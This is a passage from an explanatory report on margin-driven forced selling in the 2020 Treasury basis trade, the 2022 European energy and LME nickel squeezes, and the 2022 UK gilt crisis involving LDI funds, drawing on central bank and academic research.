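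The fund has 1.6 of capital left, and every 100 of bonds now requires 1 for the haircut and 1.56 for initial margin. That is enough for about 62 of bonds, so without new money the fund must sell 38% of its position. If the repo lender also doubles the haircut to 2%, the fund must sell 55% instead.

To shrink the trade, the fund sells bonds and buys back futures. Both transactions widen the gap that caused the loss, so every other fund with the same trade loses money too. Although the fund has no exposure to the general level of bond prices, it is heavily exposed to what other funds with the same trade do. Long-Term Capital Management was in the same position in 1998.

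Schrimpf and colleagues conclude that dealers and exchanges closed out the positions of funds that could not meet margin calls, producing a margin spiral of the kind Brunnermeier and Pedersen had modelled. They published this on 2 April 2020, and later data support part of their account better than the rest. Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021) matched hedge funds with their creditors and found that repo volumes and haircuts between them did not change during the crisis. The more heavily regulated dealers provided a larger share of the funding. Funds nevertheless cut their positions and built up cash, which Kruttli and colleagues attribute to margin pressure and expected withdrawals by the funds' investors.

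This makes it unlikely that lenders forced most of the sales by tightening repo terms. Some funds may still have had trouble borrowing, since an average can hide individual cases and a loan can become more expensive without any change in its haircut. Institutional Investor's *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren’t to Blame* reports the FSB's account that some basis traders struggled to renew their funding.

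Funds that follow fixed rules also sold. Volatility-control funds, which managed perhaps $300 billion, sell shares when volatility rises. Risk-parity funds, with around $400 billion, borrow to hold more bonds, assuming bonds will rise when shares fall. When shares and bonds fell together, these funds cut their leverage and sold both, according to Schrimpf and colleagues. Such rules can trigger sales without a margin call, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

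### What the Federal Reserve bought

The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by 0.64 percentage points between 9 and 18 March, equivalent to a price fall of roughly 6%. The Federal Reserve first offered dealers large repo loans, but dealers took up relatively little of the money. Their own risk limits and capital rules left them no room for more bonds, and borrowing cash did not change that.

Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) argues in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020* that the Federal Reserve's outright bond purchases brought yields down. Yields began to fall when the Federal Reserve stepped up its buying on 19 March, and there was a similar link between purchases and yields for mortgage-backed securities, which it also bought. The Federal Reserve had bought about $670 billion of securities by the time Schrimpf and colleagues wrote, and Vissing-Jorgensen puts its Treasury purchases at $1 trillion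 for the first quarter. Announcements had less effect, which makes sense if sellers needed cash that week to meet margin calls, since a promise to buy bonds later would not provide it.

### How much of the selling came from margin calls

Hedge funds probably cut their Treasury holdings by somewhat more than $200 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that leveraged funds reduced their short positions in futures by roughly $200 billion in March and April. Investors in the Cayman Islands, where many hedge funds are legally based, sold a similar amount of Treasuries. Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter #7*, cites an estimate from the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, that hedge funds' holdings fell by $242 billion, or 17%, in March alone. The most leveraged funds sold the most, which fits the margin explanation. The $242 billion covers several strategies, though,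 and the basis trade may have accounted for only about $100 billion.

These figures are also an upper limit on what margin calls forced hedge funds to sell, because the funds chose to make some of the sales. Kruttli and colleagues found that few investors had withdrawn money by then, so part of the selling was precautionary. The Chicago exchange's increase in margin on Treasury futures may also have come too late to explain the worst week. CFR says it required up to $75 billion of extra cash within a couple of days, but dates it to late March, after yields had peaked. Variation margin must have mattered more in the worst week, and hedge funds' gross payments and receipts of it did increase more than tenfold.

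Another measure of the effect is the cash that initial margin took out of the financial system. Clearing houses held $415 billion more collateral than before, slightly less than half of it in cash. Their deposits at the Federal Reserve grew by about as much as that cash, from about $70 billion to more than $270 billion. So initial margin took out about $200 billion across all products, and firms paid much of it from deposits they already had.

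Other investors sold for reasons that had little to do with margin. Vissing-Jorgensen attributes the rise in yields to the cash needs of mutual funds, foreign official institutions and hedge funds. Investors were withdrawing money from the mutual funds. Foreign central banks were selling dollar reserves, and CFR's *Did the Dollar’s Position as the Leading Reserve Currency Help Hold Treasury* argues that their sales made the Federal Reserve's job harder. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO acknowledge that margin was not "the sole or predominant cause" of the rush for cash.

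The damage from these sales depended on how much dealers could absorb. The stock of Treasuries outside the Federal Reserve had grown by more than $3 trillion since the start of 2017, according to Liberty Street Economics (2022), the New York Fed's research blog, and dealers already held unusually large inventories. Banks in Japan and Italy bought heavily in the first quarter of 2020, but American banks were modest net sellers. With the usual buyers having little room for more, each sale moved prices more.

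*An overview of the Treasury basis trade* argues that the evidence does not show that the trade worsened the disruption. The paper is from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group with members in the financial industry. The best evidence for its view is that the bonds most involved in the trade rose in price over March, when forced sales should have made them fall. Funds may also have started selling because the market was already disorderly. But forced sellers in any feedback loop react to existing disorder, so this does not rule out that their sales made it worse. The Federal Reserve also intervened before anyone could see how far the unwinding would have gone.

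On this evidence, margin calls contributed to the selling but were probably not its largest source. They mattered more than their size suggests because leveraged funds had to meet them by a deadline, in a week when dealers had little capacity to buy.

### The same trades since 2020

The basis trade shrank after March 2020, since futures margins and financing costs no longer looked stable. By 2025 it was popular again.

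In April 2025 President Trump announced large tariffs, and share prices plunged. Treasuries rose at first, then fell sharply. On Monday 7 April the ten-year yield rose by 0.19 percentage points to 4.18%, its largest one-day rise since September 2022, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds drive US Treasury selloff amid broad deleveraging*. It passed 4.5% on Wednesday before easing a little. Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss of Reuters quoted analysts who said hedge funds were cutting the basis trade, much as in 2020.

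This evidence is weaker than the evidence for 2020. The analysts inferred the funds' behavior from prices, and bond prices could also have fallen because tariffs raised the prospect of inflation or made foreigners less willing to hold American debt. The Federal Reserve made no emergency purchases this time, so any spiral ended without them.

French government bonds fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and hedge funds were again among the sellers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that many government bond markets have highly leveraged hedge funds pursuing similar trades in several countries. It cites market intelligence suggesting that these funds' deleveraging contributed to the rise in French yields. French political and budget troubles also contributed.

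Other trades were bets on volatility rather than Treasury trades. Mannix (2026), in *How hedge funds ‘hooked’ on carry fuelled rates mayhem in Europe*, points to traders who had bet that volatility would stay low and who may have left the market prone to break under stress. These traders typically earn a steady income by selling options, and they hedge by selling as prices fall, like the banks that replaced the portfolio insurers.

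The French sell-off stayed fairly contained. Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reports that short-term funding was largely undisturbed, so funds that wanted to keep their bonds could probably still borrow against them. The Bank of England found little spillover to other countries' bonds, and trading in British government bonds remained orderly. Hedge funds' net borrowing in the British repo market had fallen somewhat since July, but their leverage was still high by historical standards. The Bank warns that under severe stress, sales by such funds could amplify price moves and pass losses to the banks that finance them.

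## Energy and nickel margin calls in 2022

In 2022 margin calls strained companies that had sold electricity, gas or metal in advance to protect themselves from falling prices. Prices rose very fast after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and gas exports to Europe dropped. By late August the benchmark European gas price was €339 per megawatt-hour, 18 times its level at the start of 2021, according to the European Central Bank (ECB) article *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, 2022). In March 2020 leveraged funds had lost money on assets they owned, whereas in 2022 the losses fell on sellers. Many of these sellers were utilities and producers that would eventually earn more from the higher prices, but their margin was due long before that income arrived.

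### How a sound hedge can drain a company of cash

Suppose a hydroelectric producer expects to generate 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity next year. It sells futures on all of that output at €100 per megawatt-hour, which fixes its income at €100 million. It posts 15% of that, or €15 million, as initial margin.

The price then rises to €300. The producer has lost €200 million on its futures and must pay that sum immediately as variation margin. The position is now worth €300 million, and if higher volatility also doubles the margin rate to 30%, initial margin rises to €90 million. The producer has to find €275 million, almost three times its expected income for the year.

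The hedge still works. If the price stays at €300, the producer will sell its electricity for €300 million and, after the €200 million loss on the futures, keep the €100 million it planned. If the price falls back to €100, the futures loss reverses. Either way, the only extra cost is interest, which is about €8 million on €275 million borrowed for nine months at 4%.

The producer may be unable to borrow the money. Its clearing member would then close the position by buying back the futures at €300, which would make the €200 million loss final and leave the producer without a hedge. If the price later fell back to €100, the electricity would bring in €100 million, half of what the producer had already lost.

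A gas-fired producer has some protection because it usually buys gas futures to fix its fuel costs. When gas and electricity prices rise together, its gains on gas partly offset its losses on electricity. A hydroelectric producer has no fuel to hedge, and in a dry year it may not generate all the power it has sold. If its output fell 20% short, it would lose €40 million on futures for electricity it could not generate. Drought and heat reduced European hydroelectric and nuclear output in the summer of 2022.

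Price rises also put more pressure on sellers than equal price falls put on buyers, because a sold position grows as it loses money, while a bought position shrinks. The leveraged fund described earlier, with 10 of capital and a 10% margin rate, had to sell 9 after a 1% fall. If it had instead sold futures worth 100, a 1% rise would leave it with 9 of capital and a position worth 101, and it would have to buy back 11. In general, a seller at leverage limit L must buy back (L + 1)% of its position for each 1% rise, whereas a buyer must sell (L − 1)% for each 1% fall. At a limit of one, the buyer never has to sell, but the seller must still buy back 2% or find more cash. A spiral of forced purchases can therefore start at much lower leverage than a spiral of forced sales.

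### How large the calls were

Initial margin on Dutch gas futures, the European benchmark, almost doubled as a share of contract value in the two months to the end of April 2022. By then it was about five times its level a year earlier, according to the Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Aspects of Commodities Markets* (2023). Variation margin across all products at European clearing houses peaked at about $70 billion.

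Worldwide, initial margin rose by almost $100 billion in the year to February 2022. The same data show a rise of $160 billion in the March 2020 episode, though they cover fewer clearing houses than the $300 billion figure for that month. The 2022 shock was smaller overall because it was mostly confined to commodities, but more of it reached firms that were not banks. Wendt (2023), speaking for the EU securities regulator, ESMA, also singled out non-financial companies as the ones under stress.

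In March 2022, some clearing members multiplied their clients' initial margin by 1.5 to 2, so many companies owed more than the clearing house required. With a multiplier of 1.5, the hydroelectric producer would have to post €135 million instead of €90 million. Commodity firms complained that clearing members changed these multipliers with little notice or explanation, according to the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO's *Margin dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets in 2022* (2023). One firm successfully challenged its multiplier by explaining its business to the clearing member.

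Seven of the 12 clearing houses in the standard-setters' survey faced price moves larger than those in their most extreme stress-test scenario.

Helge Haugane, head of gas and power at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, estimated that Europe's margin calls came to more than €1.5 trillion, excluding Britain (Rashad, 2022, *Wide demand reduction only feasible solution to Europe energy crisis*). This is hard to reconcile with the clearing houses' much lower figures. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing Commodity Markets and Financial Stability* puts the largest increase in margin at European Union and British commodity clearing houses at €29 billion, or 11%, in August, which implies a total of roughly €260 billion beforehand. Haugane may have added up calls over many months or included private contracts. Companies are unlikely to have needed €1.5 trillion in cash at any one time,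 so his estimate is best taken as a sign of alarm in the industry.

Not every energy company faced margin calls when prices rose. Furtuna and colleagues estimated that about half of the energy firms using gas and power derivatives would owe more margin if prices rose further. On average, the power producers in their data would have gained on their power derivatives, although the data did not include the firms' physical contracts.

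### Did higher margins drive hedgers away?

Higher margin makes hedging more expensive, so companies that cannot finance the margin buy back their futures or stop selling new ones. With fewer sellers, each purchase moves the price further, which raises measured volatility and so raises margin again.

Reasonable evidence supports the first half of this loop. In February and March 2022, the gap between buying and selling prices widened in several commodity markets, and a trade of a given size moved prices more. Outstanding contracts in the main American crude oil future fell by almost 30% after the invasion. By May, the number of commercial users with short positions in it had fallen from 36 to 31, and the number with long positions from 46 to 33. Market participants told the Financial Stability Board that trading had thinned most in contracts running for more than 18 months, which producers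 need to hedge several years of output.

But some of the apparent retreat was a move to exchanges with lower margin requirements. Between October 2021 and November 2022, euro-area gas positions fell from 1.4 to 0.7 billion megawatt-hours on the exchange ICE but rose from 0.7 to 1.9 billion on EEX, where initial margin was lower for a time. Combined positions on the two exchanges grew by about a quarter. The number of firms using energy derivatives in the euro area also rose by 30% between January and September 2022, although the new firms were small.

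Other companies moved their hedges into private contracts. In a liquidity swap, a bank takes over a company's futures and gives it a private contract with the same exposure to prices. The company posts no initial margin and pays variation margin only once its loss passes an agreed threshold. If the hydroelectric producer had a threshold of €50 million and paid only the excess, it would owe €150 million after the price rise. With futures, it would have paid or deposited €290 million. The bank supplies the rest of the cash and takes the risk that the producer fails, in return for a fee. Banks offered these swaps mainly to companies with good credit ratings, so companies with weaker credit, which needed the swaps most, had less access to them.

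On this evidence, margin requirements pushed some hedgers out of the market, at least in the spring of 2022. It is less clear how much their absence added to volatility, because the war and the gas shortage would have made prices volatile anyway.

### State credit lines and wider collateral

Banks provided much of the cash for margin calls. Euro-area banks' credit lines to power producers doubled between March and April 2022, from about €3 billion to more than €6 billion. Lending to a hedged producer is fairly safe as long as the producer can deliver, because the price rise that causes its margin call also makes its future output more valuable. But four banks handled about 85% of exchange-traded energy positions at the end of August, and they had to pay the clearing house if a client could not. A quarter of energy firms also borrowed from the banks that cleared their trades, which exposed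 those banks to the same firms through both loans and clearing.

Governments added their own support, as Germany had done earlier in the year by guaranteeing credit lines. SweetCrude Reports' *Europe props up energy firms amid liquidity crunch* lists the measures that others announced within nine days:

| Date in 2022 | Support |
|---|---|
| 31 August | Austria grants a €2 billion credit line |
| 4 September | Finland offers €10 billion and Sweden 250 billion kronor ($23.7 billion) in guarantees |
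| 6 September | Switzerland sets up a safety net for the power company Axpo |
| 6 September | Finland's state investment company agrees to lend the utility Fortum €2.35 billion |
| 8 September | Britain announces a £40 billion scheme |

Most of these sums were limits on what companies could draw. The Financial Stability Board found no information on how much of such support energy firms in the European Union used. The case for the support was that the companies would be able to repay once they delivered their electricity, and that a company's failure could disrupt supply. But companies that expect a rescue have less reason to keep cash for the next crisis.

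The European Union also temporarily widened the collateral clearing houses could accept. Non-financial clearing members could post bank guarantees without backing them with other assets, and all clearing members could use guarantees from public bodies. This did not help with variation margin, which firms must pay in cash. A guarantee could cover at most the €75 million of extra initial margin in the €275 million that the hydroelectric producer needed. A bank guarantee also makes the clearing house depend on the bank that issued it, which may be under strain in the same crisis.

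### The nickel squeeze

Nickel trading on the London Metal Exchange (LME) broke down in March 2022, though most commodity markets kept working throughout the year. Over three trading days, from Friday 4 to Tuesday 8 March, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from about $27,000 to over $101,000 a tonne. The exchange hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to find out why and published the findings in *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023).

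Some producers had sold large amounts of nickel forward long before the invasion. Four market users were each short between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes, so they would lose money if the price rose. Press reports in February had named the Chinese producer Tsingshan as one of the large short sellers.

These hedges were weaker than the electricity producer's. Some of the producers made nickel pig iron, a low-grade product that sells at local prices, but hedged it with a contract for nearly pure nickel. When the exchange price soared, the value of their output did not necessarily rise with it. Part of their loss on the hedge could therefore be permanent, which gave banks a reason not to lend them money for margin calls.

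The largest short positions were also mostly outside the exchange, in private contracts with banks and brokers. A bank that had such a contract with a producer would typically sell futures on the exchange to offset it. If the producer stopped paying margin, the bank still had to pay the clearing house margin on those futures, so it had good reason to buy them back. Producers and other clients missed margin payments on private contracts on 7 and 8 March, and two clients accounted for more than $2 billion of the missed payments. The exchange could not see the private contracts, although they led to futures purchases in its market.

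As prices rose, small purchases began to have very large effects:

| Period in March 2022 | Short positions closed (lots of 6 tonnes) | Price rise | Average gap between buying and selling prices, per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 4 | 4,500 | 7% | $33 |
| Mon 7, 1 to 7 a.m. | 1,300 | 21% | $136 |
| Mon 7, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 10,200 | 40% | $148 |
| Tue 8, 1 to 8:15 a.m. | 1,400 | 60% | $433 |

On Tuesday the nickel price rose by about 43% for every 1,000 lots of short positions closed, compared with less than 2% on Friday. Other trades also affected the price, so this is only a rough measure. But when the two main buyers closing short positions stopped placing orders at $100,000, the price fell to about $80,000 within minutes, which is strong evidence that forced buying was holding it up.

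LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, collected nearly $16 billion of margin for Friday and Monday. It normally called $391 million of variation margin a day across all metals. Unlike most clearing houses, it did not pay this money out to members with gains, who could use their gains only to reduce their own initial margin. The calls therefore took cash out of the market. Early on Monday afternoon LME Clear stopped making calls during the day and postponed another $4.9 billion of calls until the next morning. That gave members a few more hours to find cash, but the nickel price kept rising.

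The exchange had automatic price bands, which rejected trades too far from recent prices. Its staff treated them as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. When the bands started to reject genuine trades on Monday, staff in Hong Kong widened the limit for nickel from $2,350 to $6,000. At 4:49 a.m. London time on Tuesday, junior staff switched the bands off without telling senior managers. Less than an hour later, the price rose from $70,000 to over $101,000 in 24 minutes. A board member in London saw the prices when he woke at about 5:30, and the exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

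### The cancelled trades

At a price of $80,000, LME Clear would have had to call for about $20 billion more in margin. The FCA believes this would probably have caused several members to default. Later on Tuesday the exchange cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, worth $12 billion, saying the market had been disorderly. If it had only suspended trading, Tuesday's prices would have remained the latest basis for margin.

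The hedge fund Elliott, which had sold nickel that morning, sued the exchange over about $456 million of lost profit, and the trading firm Jane Street sued it over about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Elliott argued that the exchange had no power to cancel the trades. Jane Street complained that traders must be able to rely on trades they make in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

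The economic argument behind that complaint is that a squeeze ends when somebody sells to the desperate buyers, and traders who expect an exchange to cancel their profits have less reason to sell. Share dealers had the same worry during the flash crash of 2010. But the profits depended on members being able to pay. If several had defaulted, the sellers might not have received the full amount, and traders in other metals could have lost money too.

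The High Court dismissed the claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. According to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*, the appeal judges held that the exchange was legally required to have the power to cancel trades after extreme price moves. They accepted that the trades were Elliott's property, but Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that this property had always been subject to that power.

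In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million, its first fine against a British exchange. The fine was for poor controls and training before and during the squeeze, so it does not contradict the court rulings. The FCA found that the price could not have risen so fast if the bands had worked as designed. A slower rise would have given holders of short positions time to borrow or to settle privately with the banks, though it would not have removed the positions. The exchange now requires weekly reports of positions in private contracts, so it can see large short positions as they build up.

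## The UK government bond crisis of September 2022

In September 2022, while European utilities were still looking for cash to meet margin calls, British pension schemes ran into a similar problem. Higher interest rates had improved most schemes' finances, but the funds through which they held British government bonds, called gilts, had to find collateral within days. The government announced tax cuts and extra spending in its "mini-budget" on 23 September, and gilt prices fell faster than at any time since at least 2000. The funds sold gilts to reduce their debts, and these sales lowered prices further until the Bank of England began buying gilts.

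### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement. The lower interest rates are, the more money it needs today to keep that promise. Suppose a scheme has promised a payment in 40 years that will buy what £100 buys now. If inflation is 2% a year and gilts pay 3%, the scheme needs about £68 today. If gilts pay only 2%, it needs £100.

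Long-dated gilts are a natural hedge because they gain value when interest rates fall, which is also when the pension promise becomes more expensive. Index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, are the best match. But a scheme that puts all its money into gilts has none left for shares and other assets with higher expected returns. Many schemes wanted those assets because they were short of money. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter to Parliament that more than 40% of schemes were in deficit in August 2021.

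Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let schemes do both. A scheme puts part of its money into a fund, which borrows in the repo market or uses derivatives to hold more gilts than that money would buy.

Suppose an LDI fund holds gilts worth 100, with 50 of capital from pension schemes and 50 of debt, so its leverage is 2. When long-term yields rise by one percentage point, the price of a 20-year gilt falls by roughly 20%. The gilts are now worth 80 and the capital is 30, which raises leverage to 2.7. To get back to 2, the fund must either collect 10 from the schemes or sell 20 of gilts, and use the money to repay debt. If it does neither, a second one-point rise takes its leverage to 4.6, and a third leaves almost no capital.

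The scheme may be better off throughout, because its pension promises have lost more value than its assets. Like the hydroelectric producer with its futures, it has a sound hedge that needs cash at short notice. If the scheme does not send the cash, the fund starts to sell. Hall (2023), a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out that a hedge the scheme had intended to be permanent then becomes a temporary leveraged bet that ends at a bad price.

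LDI funds' leverage of 2 was far lower than that of the Treasury basis trade, but the funds owned a large share of some gilts. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) found that LDI funds held 43% of the third of gilts they favoured most. The loop gain is (L − 1) × s × M, so with leverage of 2 and a share of 43%, it reaches one if selling 1% of those gilts lowers their price by 2.3%. This assumes that every fund restores its leverage by selling, so new cash from the pension schemes would reduce the gain.

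### From the mini-budget to the end of the purchases

Cunliffe's two letters to Parliament give a day-by-day account:

| Date in 2022 | Long-term gilt yields, in percentage points | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 September | up 0.2 | The Bank announces its September interest rate decision |
| Fri 23 September | up 0.3 | Mini-budget; LDI managers report the first concerns |
| Mon 26 September | up 0.5 | Managers warn of at least £50 billion of gilt sales |
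| Tue 27 September | down 0.2, then up 0.67 | Several funds expect their capital to fall below zero |
| Wed 28 September | down more than 1 | The Bank announces purchases |
| Mon 10 October | up 0.3 (index-linked up 0.6) | The Bank doubles the maximum size of its auctions |
| Tue 11 October | smaller moves | The Bank starts to buy index-linked gilts |
| Fri 14 October | down, then up | Purchases end; the government drops a tax cut |
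| Mon 17 October | down sharply | A new Chancellor reverses more of the mini-budget |

The £50 billion of threatened sales was about four times the £12 billion or so of long-dated gilts normally traded in a day. Some funds had already tried to sell and failed. By Tuesday evening, managers were telling the Bank that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them would then have taken the gilts held as collateral and probably sold them too.

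On Wednesday the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. It rejected offers at prices it considered too high, and in the first six auctions it bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion offered. Yields still fell by more than a percentage point on the first day. LDI funds mainly needed time to collect money from their investors, and the Bank's credible promise to buy gave them that time. In March 2020, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's announcements had less effect than its purchases.

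The pressure returned in the final week, when funds learned how much money the schemes would send and how many gilts they still had to sell. Many of these were index-linked gilts, which trade in a smaller market and which the Bank had not been buying. In his second letter, Cunliffe (2022) explains that dealers who bought them often sold conventional gilts as a hedge, so the selling spread. In total, the Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts, £12.1 billion conventional and £7.2 billion index-linked, mostly from LDI managers.

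The fixed end date was risky in a nervous market, but Pinter and colleagues think it helped because it gave schemes a reason to send money promptly. The Bank was also buying bonds while inflation was above 10% and it was trying to tighten monetary policy. *Stable gilts and stable prices* (Bandera and Stevens, 2024) finds that the purchases calmed the gilt market without materially changing the Bank's monetary stance.

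### Why pooled funds were slower to raise cash

Pension schemes as a group had plenty of assets. Even at the height of the crisis, LDI funds' debt was no more than 15 to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes. But the funds' lenders had a claim only on the funds' own assets.

*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension scheme with £100 that wants £150 of gilts. If the scheme borrows the extra £50 itself, a 20% price fall leaves it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, and it has no need to sell. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall wipes out the fund, even though the scheme still has £70 in cash. A reader commented under the article that British schemes can apparently borrow only for temporary cash needs, so the first arrangement may not have been open to them.

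A fund with a single client had to wait for only one scheme to approve a transfer, while a pooled fund typically had more than 20 small schemes as investors, each with its own trustees. Each scheme in a pooled fund also had a reason to hold back, because it would benefit if the others rescued the fund.

In the week after the mini-budget, pooled funds sold about 12 percentage points more of their gilts than single-client funds did. The gap was about 9 points by the end of October. Pinter and colleagues compared funds with the same manager and gilts of similar duration (sensitivity to interest rates), and adjusted for leverage. The two groups had behaved somewhat differently before the crisis, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it remained substantial after adjusting for the earlier trend. Pooled funds held only 19% of the assets in the sample, so they cannot account for most of the selling.

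Life insurers held similar assets and paid nearly £70 billion of variation margin in the third quarter of 2022, but they sold almost no gilts. Because their debts were on their own balance sheets, they could use any suitable asset to meet a margin call without waiting for an investor's approval.

### How much of the fall came from forced sales

The mini-budget and the forced sales lowered gilt prices in the same few days. To separate their effects, Pinter and colleagues used records of almost every gilt, repo and derivatives trade. They reasoned that two gilts with similar maturities should react alike to news about taxes or interest rates, whereas forced sales should lower the price of the one that LDI funds own. They therefore compared the gilts that LDI funds held most heavily at the start of September (the top third) with other gilts of similar maturity, using prices from the same hour.

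Prices of the two groups moved together until 23 September. By 27 September the heavily held gilts had become 6.9% cheaper relative to the others. The gap closed when the Bank intervened, reopened to 7.8% by 11 October and was gone by the end of the month. This recovery is good evidence of forced selling, since the gap should have lasted if the funds had sold because of bad news about those particular gilts.

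The 6.9% estimate is cautious because it leaves out any effect of the sales on gilts that LDI funds did not own. In a simpler comparison, the most heavily held gilts fell by 23% and the least held by 6.3%, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. That difference is probably too high an estimate, because LDI funds preferred long-dated gilts, which lose more when interest rates rise. Pinter and colleagues attribute about half of the total fall to forced sales, based on a rough calculation. Forced sales would account for about 30% of the 23% fall under their cautious estimate and about 73% under the simpler comparison.

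In the basic model of the loop, the share of the fall that comes from forced sales equals the loop gain. If the gain is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2%, and forced sales account for half of the total. A gain of 0.5 may understate the danger because it is an average over days in which the Bank interrupted the spiral. The gain would probably have risen on 28 September if lenders had started to sell the collateral of failed funds.

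The funds in this study sold about £25 billion of gilts in five weeks, 30% of it before the Bank's intervention. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, defined the sector more broadly, to include pension schemes and insurers. By that definition, the sector sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70% of the sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*.

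Some potential buyers seem to have waited. Hedge funds were profiting from bets that gilt prices would fall, so they could probably afford to buy. In the two weeks after the mini-budget they bought £8.6 billion of gilts, 44% of it on the morning of 28 September, just before the Bank's announcement. Pinter and colleagues suggest that the funds were trying to time the bottom of the market, perhaps because they expected the Bank to act. They stress that this evidence is only indicative, since leveraged funds may also hesitate to buy for fear that prices will fall further.

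### The case for blaming the mini-budget

Forced sales may account for half of the fall in gilt prices but deserve less than half of the blame, because something else had to start the fall. Liz Truss, then prime minister, later claimed that LDI funds were the main cause. She cited a Bank of England working paper, which found that institutions more exposed to cash calls sold more gilts. A former Bank official rejected her claim in Central Banking's *BoE and bond vigilantes ‘not responsible for 2022 gilts crisis’*. The finding helps explain who sold during the crisis, but it is not evidence about why prices started to fall.

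Ilzetzki (2024), in *UK Financial Crisis of 2022*, also treats the mini-budget as the main cause, but concludes that investors expected the Bank to raise interest rates to offset its inflationary effect. He disputes the common view that they had lost faith in Britain's ability to manage its debt. If they had feared that inflation would erode the debt, yields on conventional gilts should have risen more than those on index-linked gilts, but both rose by the same amount. If they had feared outright default, he argues, long-term interest rates should have risen most, but the jump was in short-term rates.

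This explains the initial rise in yields well, but forced sales make the evidence harder to interpret. LDI funds were selling index-linked gilts, which could have raised their yields even if investors expected more inflation. The 30-year yield also rose by well over a percentage point in four days, so the pattern across maturities depends a good deal on the dates compared.

Events in October suggest that fiscal policy continued to matter. On 17 October, after the Bank had stopped buying bonds, the new Chancellor reversed more of the mini-budget and yields fell sharply. The 30-year yield was then 0.6 percentage points higher than on 22 September, compared with increases of 0.35 points in the United States and 0.42 in Germany. But LDI funds had raised tens of billions of pounds in new capital by then, so the fall in yields does not isolate the effect of fiscal policy either.

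The funds had also become weaker in the weeks before the mini-budget. Their leverage rose from 1.9 at the start of September to almost 2.4, because gilt prices were falling and the funds had borrowed another £17 billion. The best explanation is that the mini-budget started the sudden fall in gilt prices and the LDI funds' small buffers against losses roughly doubled it.

### Larger buffers and a new lending facility

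Before the crisis, risk managers and regulators had typically assumed that yields would rise by at most one percentage point within a few days. Cunliffe confirmed to MPs that the Bank had run no stress tests on LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) explains that 1.7 points cover a five-day rise in 30-year index-linked yields expected about once in a century, and the other 0.8 points leave the fund with enough collateral to keep operating while it raises new money. Funds may use the buffer during a crisis and rebuild it afterwards, so the standard should not itself force them to sell.

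The fund in the earlier example, with leverage of 2, would roughly meet this standard if it could use all its gilts as collateral. After a 2.5 percentage point rise in yields, its gilts would be worth about 57 against debts of 50.

The staff paper uses five-day moves because the committee expects schemes to deliver collateral within five days. A fund whose schemes take longer should have a larger buffer. This partly addresses the criticism from Pinter and colleagues, who think the separation between funds and schemes was a bigger problem than leverage. The Pensions Regulator (2024) put the recommendation into guidance within a month, and Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds are based, adopted similar measures in 2024. Larger buffers require schemes to hold more liquid assets, which leaves them less to invest in higher-return assets.

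The Bank also created the Contingent NBFI Repo Facility to lend directly to non-banks, and opened it for applications in January 2025. According to the Bank's *Market Notice*, insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds can borrow cash against gilts for one to two weeks at a time, up to half the value of their gilt holdings. They normally need at least £2 billion of gilts to join. The Bank decides when to activate it, and will do so only if the gilt market is severely disrupted, not to help a single firm.

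Lending saves the Bank from having to buy bonds, but a loan does not restore a fund's capital. An LDI fund that borrows from the Bank can meet a margin call, but its leverage stays too high. The facility is more useful to a pension scheme, which can borrow against its own gilts and pass the cash to its LDI fund as new capital. Many of the small schemes in pooled funds probably own too few gilts to qualify, although the pooled fund itself might qualify.

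Gilt yields have since risen well above their 2022 levels without another spiral. The 30-year yield reached 5.7% in September 2025, but AJ Bell's *Three years after the mini-Budget, why isn’t the market panicking* (2025) points out that it had taken a year to rise by 1.2 points. Funds therefore had ample time to post collateral, which made this a much easier test than 2022.

### What about 50 firms expected of one another

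An ordinary stress test examines whether each firm would survive a shock, but tends to miss how the firms' responses would affect one another. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part. Researchers have since used the exercise as a basis for simulations with AI agents.

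In the scenario, a geopolitical shock raises gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points over ten trading days. The extra yield investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults. In the first round, firms calculated their losses and margin calls and told the Bank how they would respond. The Bank combined the answers and checked whether they were compatible.

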